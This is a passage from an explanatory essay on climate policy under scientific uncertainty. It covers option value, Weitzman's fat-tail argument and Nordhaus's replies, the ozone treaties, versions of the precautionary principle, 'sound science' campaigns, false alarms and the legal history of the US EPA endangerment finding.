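The example assumes that the programme will work just as well in ten years. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so emissions in the meantime could do damage that later cuts can't prevent. If those emissions lock in half of the £100 billion of damage, a country that waits and gets bad news pays £40 billion for the programme and still suffers £50 billion of damage. The average cost of waiting is then £45 billion, so acting now is the better choice. The same is true whenever waiting locks in more than £40 billion of damage.

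Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made the classic argument for keeping such options open. People who preserve a wilderness can still build on it later, but once they build, they can't restore it after learning how valuable it was. Preservation therefore has value beyond its expected benefits when people expect to learn more.

Advocates and opponents of early action can both use this argument, because emissions and spending are both hard to undo. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) analyses the tension between emitting less to avoid irreversible damage and investing less to avoid wasted equipment. His simulations in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases. If a country can make up for early emissions by cutting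 harder later, those emissions barely reduce its choices. Their irreversibility matters to this argument only if, after bad news, people would want to remove gas faster than they can. Later models differ on whether the irreversibility of emissions or of spending matters more.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how close the choice between acting now and waiting can be. In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and ends the emissions of a pollutant, 2 per cent of which disappears each year. Each ton now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that will become either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Adopting the policy now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but waiting to learn the new damage figure is worth $0.09 billion more. If the pollutant disappears at 1 per cent a year, acting now is better by $0.16 billion. Pindyck says the rate for greenhouse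 gases is closer to 0.5 per cent, and at that rate acting now is better by about $0.33 billion.

Because the costs are invented, this isn't evidence about real climate policy. Slower decay also increases the total damage from each ton, so the answer changes partly because the pollutant is more harmful, not only because choices are lost.

Pindyck's model also gives a result that favours waiting. If the damage per ton will be $0 or $40, instead of $10 or $30, the average is unchanged but waiting becomes better than acting now by $0.51 billion. With decay at 1 per cent a year, waiting is still better by $0.34 billion. If the damage turns out to be high, society will adopt the policy whether or not it has waited. It would regret acting early only if the damage turned out to be low, and wider uncertainty makes the low figure lower.

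The case for waiting assumes that research will produce an answer in time. Anyone who decided in 1979 to wait for a narrower range of climate sensitivity would have waited about four decades while carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere. Research also continues after emissions cuts begin, so a government doesn't have to choose between acting and learning. The case for waiting is strongest for large, unrecoverable investments and questions that research will probably settle soon, and much weaker for measures that are cheap or easily reversed.

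### Why a wider range can raise the expected damage

Pindyck's 2001 example assumes that damage is proportional to pollution. If damage rises faster than warming, uncertainty can raise the expected damage even when average warming stays the same.

Suppose damage equals the square of the warming. A certain 3°C does 9 units of damage. Now suppose the warming will be either 1.5°C or 4.5°C, with equal probability, so that the mean is still 3°C and the standard deviation is 1.5°C. The damage will be 2.25 or 20.25 units, an average of 11.25. In general:

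expected damage = mean² + standard deviation²

The uncertainty adds a quarter to the expected damage, because the extra damage at 4.5°C outweighs the damage avoided at 1.5°C. If damage rose with the cube of warming, the uncertainty would add three-quarters.

Uncertainty also makes emissions cuts more valuable here. Sensitivity multiplies the effect of emissions, so the same cut prevents more warming if sensitivity is high. A policy that cut warming by a tenth would prevent 1.71 units of damage in the certain case and 2.14 in the uncertain one. A policy that cooled the planet by a fixed 0.3°C would prevent 1.71 units in both.

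The conclusion depends on the shape of the damage curve. If damage levelled off at high temperatures, perhaps because little was left to lose, a wider range of possible warming could reduce the average damage. Few studies have estimated damage above about 2.5°C, so economists mostly assume the shape of the curve there. But a critic who accepts that each extra degree does more harm than the last can't also treat uncertainty about the warming as harmless.

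### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman's 2009 paper extends this argument to the far end of the range. His "dismal theorem" rests on three assumptions.

1. **Losses hurt more as people get poorer, without limit.** At the degree of risk aversion he considers plausible, an extra pound is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 100 times as much to someone who has lost nine-tenths of it. As consumption approaches zero, the value of a pound approaches infinity.
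2. **The possible damage has no known limit.** Extreme warming could reduce consumption to almost nothing.
3. **People must learn from limited data how widely outcomes vary.** They can't rule out a much greater spread than the data suggest.

Scientists could almost ignore the extremes of a bell curve if they knew its spread exactly. When they have to estimate the spread, they must average over many possible curves, including very wide ones. The resulting distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get worse. More data make the tail less important but never remove it, because the record contains almost no extreme events.

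In Weitzman's model, as possible disasters get worse, the value of an extra pound rises faster than their probability falls. Worse disasters therefore add more to the average value than milder ones, and the average becomes infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up nearly everything for slightly less warming.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) illustrates the difference between fat and thin tails with two probability curves for warming by the end of the century. The curves give nearly the same probability of warming above 4.5°C but different probabilities of much greater warming.

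| Warming of at least | Thin-tailed curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

Pindyck assumes that 10°C of warming would destroy 91 per cent of consumption, far more than the 19 per cent in a standard economic model. On that assumption, a pound guaranteed to people in that future would be worth, on average, 13 times as much as a pound today under the thin-tailed curve and infinitely more under the fat-tailed curve.

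Weitzman also tried to estimate how likely extreme warming is. He averaged the upper limits of the 22 sensitivity studies cited by the IPCC in 2007, and added an allowance for carbon released by thawing soils. This gave a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

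He thought economists should distrust any cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the worst outcomes, and that anyone who ignores those outcomes should have to justify doing so. He described the theorem as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle". It supported more caution about emissions, but he said he didn't know how much more, and he did not conclude that governments should spend everything they have.

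### Whether the loss is really infinite

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus rejected the first assumption. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, the world would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it was to hit. But societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would ruin them. Pindyck agrees that an extra pound would be very valuable to people close to starvation, but says its value would still be finite.

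Limiting the value of an extra pound makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the limit. The next table uses Pindyck's two curves and holds that value constant once warming reaches a chosen temperature.

| Value stops rising at | Average value, thin tail | Average value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63.1 |
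| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

The thin-tailed curve gives the higher value when the limit is low, because it puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. When the limit is high, the fat-tailed result depends mainly on temperatures that nobody can study.

Weitzman had anticipated this objection and accepted that a limit was necessary. He based his own on the amount people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. For an individual life, the equivalent figure is roughly 100 times a year's consumption. If the figure for civilisation is also 100, his formula implies that people would give up a third of their consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of its end, rising to 83 per cent if the figure is 1,000. Both answers are finite, but no one knows which figure to use.

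### Whether the tail is fat enough

Nordhaus also disputed the probabilities. Averaging the upper limits of many studies gives a weak study as much influence as a strong one. He compared an estimate based on ten observations with another based on 10,000. The average of their upper limits is about 18 times the limit calculated from all the observations together. Researchers should combine the evidence before finding the limit, as Sherwood's team later did. Weitzman's average implied a 5 per cent chance that sensitivity itself, before any allowance for thawing soils, exceeded 7°C. Cooper and colleagues estimated a 5 per cent chance that it exceeded 4.0°C.

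Nordhaus also proposed a physical upper limit on climate sensitivity. Antarctic ice shows that temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, this correlation exaggerates how much warming the gas causes. Nordhaus therefore treated the resulting estimate of about 11°C as an upper bound and suggested cutting off the range at around 12°C.

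A ceiling on warming limits the loss only if people know how much damage 12°C of warming would do. Weitzman had argued that they don't, and that the economic damage would be effectively unlimited even if warming had a limit.

To estimate how likely extreme damage is, Nordhaus examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Very deep falls were too rare to produce an infinite expected loss unless people were much more averse to risk than economists normally find. But most of these falls came from wars and depressions that struck one country or region while others could still trade and send aid, so they are weak evidence about a collapse that affects everyone. Weitzman argued that such records can't settle how likely extreme damage is.

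Nordhaus also objects that the theorem leaves out policy. If no available measure could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between measures. This objection has limited force for climate change, because cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely.

Nordhaus concluded that nobody had found conclusive evidence that the tail of unlikely, extreme outcomes outweighs everything else, though he agreed that it could matter a great deal. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), he found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

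Extreme outcomes can make up most of the expected loss even when that loss is finite. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, estimates that around half or more of the expected loss from climate change comes from outcomes the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely", meaning a probability of no more than 5 per cent. He points out that people routinely insure against risks less likely than that, such as car crashes.

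If Cooper's lower estimate of the upper limit is right, Quiggin's share may be too high, and acting early against the worst cases may be less valuable than that share implies. But a 5 per cent chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.0°C doesn't show whether that 5 per cent lies mostly just above 4°C or well beyond it. Waiting is unlikely to settle this soon, because evidence about the most extreme values accumulates most slowly.

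## The ozone and climate treaties: agreeing to act before the proof was complete

In 1987, more than 20 countries agreed to halve their use of chemicals that scientists suspected, but had not yet established, were destroying the ozone layer. Five years later, governments accepted similar reasoning in the UN climate convention, agreeing that a lack of full certainty should not delay action against a serious threat. Supporters of early action on climate change often cite the ozone agreement as a precedent.

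### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1988

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone.

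Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. Molina and Rowland still called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans that December, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021), a history from an environmental advocacy institute.

US authorities disagreed about whether the hypothesis justified action. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, records that Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975. The same month, a federal task force postponed its decision until the National Academy of Sciences reported. In July, the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a request for a ban, citing insufficient evidence. The Academy's report of September 1976 supported the hypothesis but advised the government to delay regulation. A month later, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental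 Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a phase-out anyway. Alexander Schmidt, the head of the FDA, called it a case of "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk".

The agencies ordered the ban in March 1978, with exemptions for essential uses. It removed nearly half of US CFC consumption, according to the Federal Register (1993), the US government's official journal. Many manufacturers had switched to other gases or to pumps before the ban began. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) states that CFC emissions from spray cans fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

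In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate and do more research, but not to cut any chemical. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. No model had predicted this ozone hole, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, unusual winds or the sun had caused it. After an expedition in 1986, researchers would say only that chlorine chemistry "probably plays an important role".

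Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), countries agreed to cut certain CFCs to half of their 1986 levels by 1998 and to freeze production of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, in 1992.

The decisive evidence arrived within weeks. More than 100 scientists had gone to the far south that August to study the ozone hole from aircraft, balloons and the ground, according to Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (1988). Instruments on one aircraft measured a sharp rise in chlorine monoxide, a product of the suspected reaction, where ozone fell. In October the researchers concluded that chlorine chemicals were the main cause of the hole.

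In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, reported its reanalysis of nearly all the ground and satellite data. Spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than 50 per cent, and by 95 per cent at heights of 15 to 20 kilometres. The panel concluded that the "weight of evidence strongly indicates" that human-made chlorine was mainly responsible. Ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had also fallen, by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969, but the panel said only that CFCs and other gases might explain some or all of this.

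The panel also found that researchers had overstated the global loss of ozone in 1985, when they reported from satellite data that it was falling by about 1 per cent a year. They had made unjustified assumptions about how fast part of the instruments was wearing out. The corrected loss was 2 to 3 per cent over seven years, and a decline in solar activity explained some of it. In the northern winter, however, the measured losses were larger than models had predicted. The evidence available in 1987 had therefore overstated some losses and understated others, but neither error undermined the case for cutting CFCs.

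Industry and governments responded quickly to the proof. In early March 1988, DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, refused a request from three US senators to stop producing them. Three weeks later, after the panel's announcement, it said it would phase them out. WMO, the UN's weather agency, records that governments agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000. They later brought the date forward to 1996.

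Governments therefore acted on ozone in stages, making partial cuts on incomplete evidence and agreeing to a full phase-out once they had proof. Waiting for the 1988 findings would have delayed the Montreal Protocol by only about six months, but the US spray-can ban by ten years. Simulations of a world without the Protocol show severe global ozone loss by the middle of this century. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman attributed the escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

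### Why it was easier to act on CFCs than on carbon dioxide

The main reason was that little harm would have been done if Molina and Rowland had been wrong about CFCs. People would have switched deodorants unnecessarily, but the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated in 1977 that a ban would affect only between a third and a half of the country's spray cans, because the rest already used other propellants.

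The action threshold, F / (F + M), shows how much this mattered. In a 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a US government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If those benefits depended on the theory being right, F was $21 billion and M was $3,554 billion, so the United States should have acted at any probability above 0.6 per cent that the theory was right. Even if the benefits were a tenth as large, the threshold would have been about 6 per cent.

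CFCs were also easier to control. A handful of companies made most of the world's supply, and some could expect to profit from selling substitutes. The Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so staying out brought little advantage.

Carbon dioxide comes mainly from the fuels that supply most of the world's energy. Replacing them costs far more than replacing a spray-can propellant, so it takes stronger evidence to justify. The ozone case therefore doesn't show that governments should have cut carbon dioxide emissions just as fast on equally incomplete evidence. But the cheapest ways of cutting emissions, such as stopping obvious waste, needed little more proof than the spray-can ban did.

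### The precautionary clauses of 1992

Governments made the case for early action in two texts at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The Rio Declaration is a statement of principles, and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is a binding treaty that now has 198 parties.

| | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Climate convention, Article 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments should do | Apply the "precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities" | "take precautionary measures to anticipate, prevent or minimize the causes of climate change" and reduce its harmful effects |
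| When | "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage" | The same words |
| How to treat uncertainty | "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" measures | The same, but with "should not" instead of "shall not" |
| Condition on cost | The measures must be "cost-effective" | Policies should be "cost-effective so as to ensure global benefits at the lowest possible cost" |

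Damage has to be serious or irreversible, but it need not be both. A flood that wrecks a city is serious even if people can rebuild, and the extinction of an obscure beetle is irreversible even if few people would notice. Neither text defines "serious" or gives a minimum probability for a "threat".

A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a given goal. Suppose a country can avoid a million tonnes of emissions by spending £20 million on insulation or £50 million on new power plants. Insulation is the cost-effective choice, but this doesn't show that avoiding the emissions is worth £20 million, so a government could follow both clauses and still spend very little.

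The clauses also reject only the demand for "full" certainty, so a minister who insists on a 95 per cent probability of harm does not strictly contradict them. They also allow a minister to argue for delay because a later measure would be cheaper or better designed, but not solely because some doubt remains.

### The International Court of Justice's opinion of 2025

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave its opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. The opinion isn't binding, but *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* describes it as an authoritative statement of the law, particularly since the judges were unanimous. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports that the judges met privately with nine climate scientists, including the IPCC's chair, before the hearings.

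In the text, which the United Nations published as a General Assembly document, the judges relied mainly on the IPCC's reports, which the participating states and organisations agreed were the best available science. The judges repeated many of the IPCC's graded terms, including its finding that humans were "very likely" the main cause of sea-level rise since 1971. They described the risk of significant harm to the climate as "indisputably established".

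The judges treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other legal duties, such as the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Under that duty, a state must take all the reasonable steps it can, but it doesn't have to succeed. How much it must do depends on how probable and serious the harm is, and on what the state can afford. This resembles the action threshold, but the judges gave no numbers.

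States are not allowed to delay action because the science is uncertain, and they fail in their duty if they ignore "plausible indications of potential risks". An international tribunal set a much higher standard of proof in 1941, in a case about fumes from a Canadian smelter that were damaging farms in the United States. It said a state had no right to allow such pollution if the injury was serious and shown by "clear and convincing evidence".

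The Court required more evidence for compensation. A state seeking it must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between another state's breach and its own loss. The judges refused to presume this link, as some participants had asked, but they also rejected the argument that it was impossible to prove. They said scientists could often establish whether climate change had contributed to an event, but courts would have to decide case by case how much of the damage to attribute to a particular state. A state can breach its duty to prevent harm without causing any damage, but it would then owe no compensation.

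The judges hardly needed the precautionary principle to reach their conclusions, because they considered the general risk established. The principle would matter more for a poorly understood danger, such as collapsing ice cliffs, but the judges did not explain how weak the evidence could be and still count as "plausible". In *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, Foster praises their care with the principle but notes that they did not examine which emissions pathways would meet the 1.5°C goal.

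The judges also told states to use "prudence and caution" with technologies that reduce climate risks but create new ones. Foster thinks this instruction could cover schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Precaution can therefore be a reason to avoid a remedy as well as a reason to act on the original danger, and the best-known objection to the precautionary principle is based on this.

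### Whether the principle forbids everything

The precautionary principle has several versions, and they differ greatly in strength.

| Version | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse | Governments may not delay merely because they lack certainty | Rio Principle 15 |
| A duty to act | Governments should take precautions against a threat even if nobody has fully established the cause | Wingspread Statement, 1998, by a group of scientists and campaigners |
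| A reversed burden of proof | People who want to do something risky must first show that it is safe | World Charter for Nature, 1982, which opposes activities whose possible harm people do not fully understand |

Sunstein accepts the weakest version of the precautionary principle but thinks it adds little, since hardly anyone demands absolute certainty. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that the stronger versions are paralysing. A government that must prevent every possible harm cannot approve a new drug that could have side effects, but it cannot reject the drug either, because patients could die without it. Similarly, a ban on nuclear power could increase pollution from coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

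CFCs had replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, so banning them immediately in 1974 would have endangered people, and so would continuing to use them. Some of the chemicals that later replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce those too.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) with a version that applies only in certain circumstances. It tells people to compare the worst realistic outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They should do this only if:

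- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk;
- the other options could lead to an outcome they cannot accept.

The spray-can ban meets all three conditions. In 1974 nobody could reliably estimate the probability of losing the ozone layer, giving up CFC sprays was a minor inconvenience, and severe ozone loss would have been a disaster. The worst result of a ban was tolerable, so Gardiner's version permits the ban rather than forbidding every option. That version would not have supported an immediate ban on CFC refrigerators, because people cared a great deal about keeping food fresh.

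Gardiner's version avoids paralysis partly by giving no answer in many difficult cases. For climate change, scientists have useful probabilities for some outcomes, and poor countries could lose a lot from rapid cuts in energy use. People must also decide which outcomes are "realistic", and they can hardly do this without some idea of their probabilities. Sunstein later endorsed a similar rule for catastrophes of unknown probability.

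Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), instead requires a precaution to be proportionate to the threat. This means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it, and that among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer those that do less harm or cost less.

Suppose the rule is to restrict any activity that could cause a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. Greenhouse-gas emissions meet that description. The next step is to apply the same rule to each remedy:

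1. A gradually rising carbon tax would impose costs, but there is no comparably plausible mechanism by which it would cause a catastrophe, so the rule allows it.
2. An overnight ban on all fossil fuels could cause famine by stopping farm machinery and food deliveries. The rule that justifies cutting emissions would also forbid this way of doing it.
3. Reflecting sunlight might disrupt the rains on which billions of people depend. If scientists consider that plausible, the rule counts against this remedy too.

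Steel's version answers Sunstein better than Gardiner's does, because it applies to more decisions. Its weakness is that somebody must decide how plausible and severe a harm has to be to justify action. A coal company could set a low standard of evidence for economic collapse, as a campaigner could for climate disaster. Steel's consistency test requires each of them to apply the same standard to the remedy as to the threat, but it does not determine what that standard should be.

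Sunstein's objection is therefore correct for any version of the precautionary principle that treats every conceivable harm as a reason to stop, but not for versions that examine the risks on both sides. Those versions still require evidence that a danger is realistic or plausible, so even a supporter of precaution needs a standard of proof. When people can estimate the probabilities and losses, the action threshold gives a more precise answer than the principle, which is most useful when they can't.

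### The campaign for "sound science"

Some demands for stronger evidence came from companies that wanted to avoid regulation whatever the evidence showed. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", because the company could use doubt to counter the evidence that smoking caused disease.

The phrase "sound science" became a slogan in the 1990s. After the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer, the tobacco company Philip Morris and a public-relations firm set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition in 1993. The coalition presented itself as an independent group concerned about the quality of science in general. In 2001, Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz used Philip Morris's internal documents to describe how it began.

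Ong and Glantz found that Philip Morris had also promoted standards for "good epidemiology" that would have dismissed any risk ratio of 2 or less. Second-hand smoke raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, a ratio of 1.2 to 1.3, so the standards would have dismissed it. The EPA estimated that this increase caused about 3,000 deaths a year in the United States. Courts that follow the doubling rule use the same cut-off for individual claims, but Philip Morris wanted to use it to deny that there was any risk.

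Climate policy attracted similar campaigns. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute planned to make the public more aware of uncertainties in climate science. In 2002 the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised his party to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". He urged politicians to stress their commitment to sound science and warned that the scientific debate was closing against them. In 2019 he told a US Senate committee that he had been wrong.

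The demand for strong evidence may still be reasonable. Small risk ratios can result from bias or from some other difference between the people in a study. In 2002 the IPCC's rating for greenhouse gases as the main cause of recent warming was only "likely", so Luntz was right that the science was not certain. But he gave no reason in his advice to think that a probability of at least 66 per cent was too low to act on.

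People can demand proof before action for different reasons. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to the precautionary principle partly to businesses that fear short-term costs and partly to scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. Exposing the businesses' motives would not address the scientists' concern about evidence.

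Readers who can check an argument should judge it on its merits, whoever paid for it. Motives matter more when readers have to take someone's word for what the evidence shows. A person who can't check hundreds of studies has good reason to distrust a summary by a scientist whose funder wants a particular result.

One sign of a reasonable demand for proof is that evidence could satisfy it. A reasonable critic also applies the same standard to claims that a product is safe or that a regulation would be ruinous, and can explain why a false alarm would be so harmful. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. Evidence could meet that condition, and DuPont eventually stopped, but the company may still have asked for too much evidence, given how cheaply people could replace CFC sprays.

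### How common false alarms are

If precaution often leads governments to regulate harmless things, the case for demanding stronger proof is better. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a report by the European Environment Agency, tested this by collecting 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the risk was not there. Only four cases qualified. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

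| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators had not acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

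The 28 real risks include ozone depletion and global warming, both of which critics had called false alarms in the 1990s.

One genuine false alarm came in 1971, when US officials expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to destroy much of the harvest again, so they had farmers plant extra maize. The heavy losses did not recur. Another was the US warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. The third was the long US reluctance to approve irradiating food to kill germs.

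The fourth and most harmful was the US response to swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain infected 12 soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and one died. President Gerald Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The feared epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal.

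Even so, the decision may have been reasonable. The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. If spending $135 million on vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, the action threshold was about 2 per cent. Side effects and any doubt about how well the vaccine worked would raise that figure. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought it would then take too long to distribute, so waiting could have led to many deaths.

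Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, partly because of how they treated unsettled cases. They counted a precaution as a mistake only if the evidence of safety reached at least "high confidence", which the IPCC's guidance of 2000 defined as a probability of 67 to 95 per cent. Someone who put the burden of proof on the regulator could add the 32 unsettled cases to the four genuine false alarms, giving as many as 36 out of 88.

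Their definition also leaves out harm from alarms that did not lead to regulation. After a 1998 paper suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell because parents believed the claim. Health agencies never restricted the vaccine, so this scare does not count under the definition.

The review's sample is also a problem. Hansen and Tickner searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts, but most of their cases came from four works by critics of regulation, including one by Steven Milloy, who had run the tobacco industry's sound-science coalition. The review is good evidence that these critics' lists were unreliable, but it can't show how often precautionary regulation is mistaken, because the 88 cases weren't a random sample of all such regulations.

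The selection could bias the result in either direction. Critics presumably chose the examples they thought were strongest, which should make genuine false alarms more common in the sample than among regulations in general. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and fall on identifiable people, who have every reason to complain. However, critics may never hear about a useful product that a company abandoned because of a needless rule. Researchers also have less reason to keep testing a chemical once a government has banned it, so if it is harmless, they may never find out.

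## The US endangerment finding, 2009 to 2026

The climate convention left each government to decide how much evidence of a threat was enough. In the United States, Congress had already set a test in section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act. It requires EPA to set emission standards for new vehicles if its Administrator judges that they produce, or add to, pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people's health or welfare. In 2009 EPA decided that greenhouse gases met this test, a decision known as the endangerment finding. It withdrew the finding in February 2026.

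### Risk before proof of harm

Courts had already interpreted "endanger" in a dispute about lead in petrol. In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to cut lead under a clause of the Act covering fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that EPA first had to prove that lead from exhausts had harmed people.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for EPA by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The majority held that danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so a small chance of a disaster can count as a danger, as can a large chance of a milder harm. It would not require step-by-step proof of cause and effect when a law is meant to prevent harm and the science is unsettled. It also rejected the companies' argument that EPA had to consider lead from petrol by itself, because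 people also absorb lead from food, water and paint.

The following year, Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that Section 202 referred to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare, rather than pollution "which endangers" them. The House committee responsible for the bill said it wanted to endorse the Ethyl ruling and emphasise prevention.

The Supreme Court restricted this kind of reasoning in 1980, in the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the agency's policy was to set limits for carcinogens as low as industry could manage. It had not shown how dangerous 10 parts per million was. The Court struck down the new limit. Four justices, whose opinion later courts have followed, wrote that the agency must first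 show that a significant risk is more likely than not.

They said that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. But the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions. It could act if it was 60 per cent sure that a chemical killed one worker in a thousand, but not if it was 99 per cent sure that the chemical killed one in a billion.

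The Benzene case concerned a different law, so it does not strictly govern the Clean Air Act, but the two rulings are compatible. Under both, an agency may act before anyone has proved harm, though it must show that the risk is large enough to matter.

### Massachusetts v. EPA

In 1999 a group of 19 environmental organisations asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA refused in 2003, saying that the Clean Air Act did not cover global climate change. It added that regulation would be unwise even if the Act did, because the science was still developing and vehicle standards would be a piecemeal response.

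The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 2007, by five votes to four. It held that greenhouse gases were "air pollutants" under the Act and that EPA's policy views were irrelevant to the question Congress had asked. According to *Eliminating the Foundation*, a legal analysis from Harvard Law School (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey 2026), the ruling left EPA with only a "scientific judgment" to make. The agency could find that the gases endangered people, find that they did not, or explain why it could not decide.

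EPA could cite uncertainty as its reason for not deciding whether greenhouse gases were dangerous only if the uncertainty was so profound that the agency could not reach a reasoned judgement. EPA now had to take up the question even if petitioners had not proved the danger, and it needed a reason grounded in the Act if it declined to answer.

### What EPA found in 2009

EPA published its endangerment finding in December 2009, under Administrator Lisa Jackson. It split the test into two questions: whether greenhouse gases in the atmosphere endanger health or welfare, and whether new US vehicles contribute to those gases.

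Jackson answered the first question by following the Ethyl ruling. She described a sliding scale on which a more severe harm needed less probability and a more likely harm needed less severity, and said she could find endangerment from a catastrophic harm even if it was unlikely. She did not have to rely on small likelihoods for the basic science, because the IPCC's 2007 report had rated it "very likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. That rating means a probability of at least 90 per cent, which is far more than the Benzene case required.

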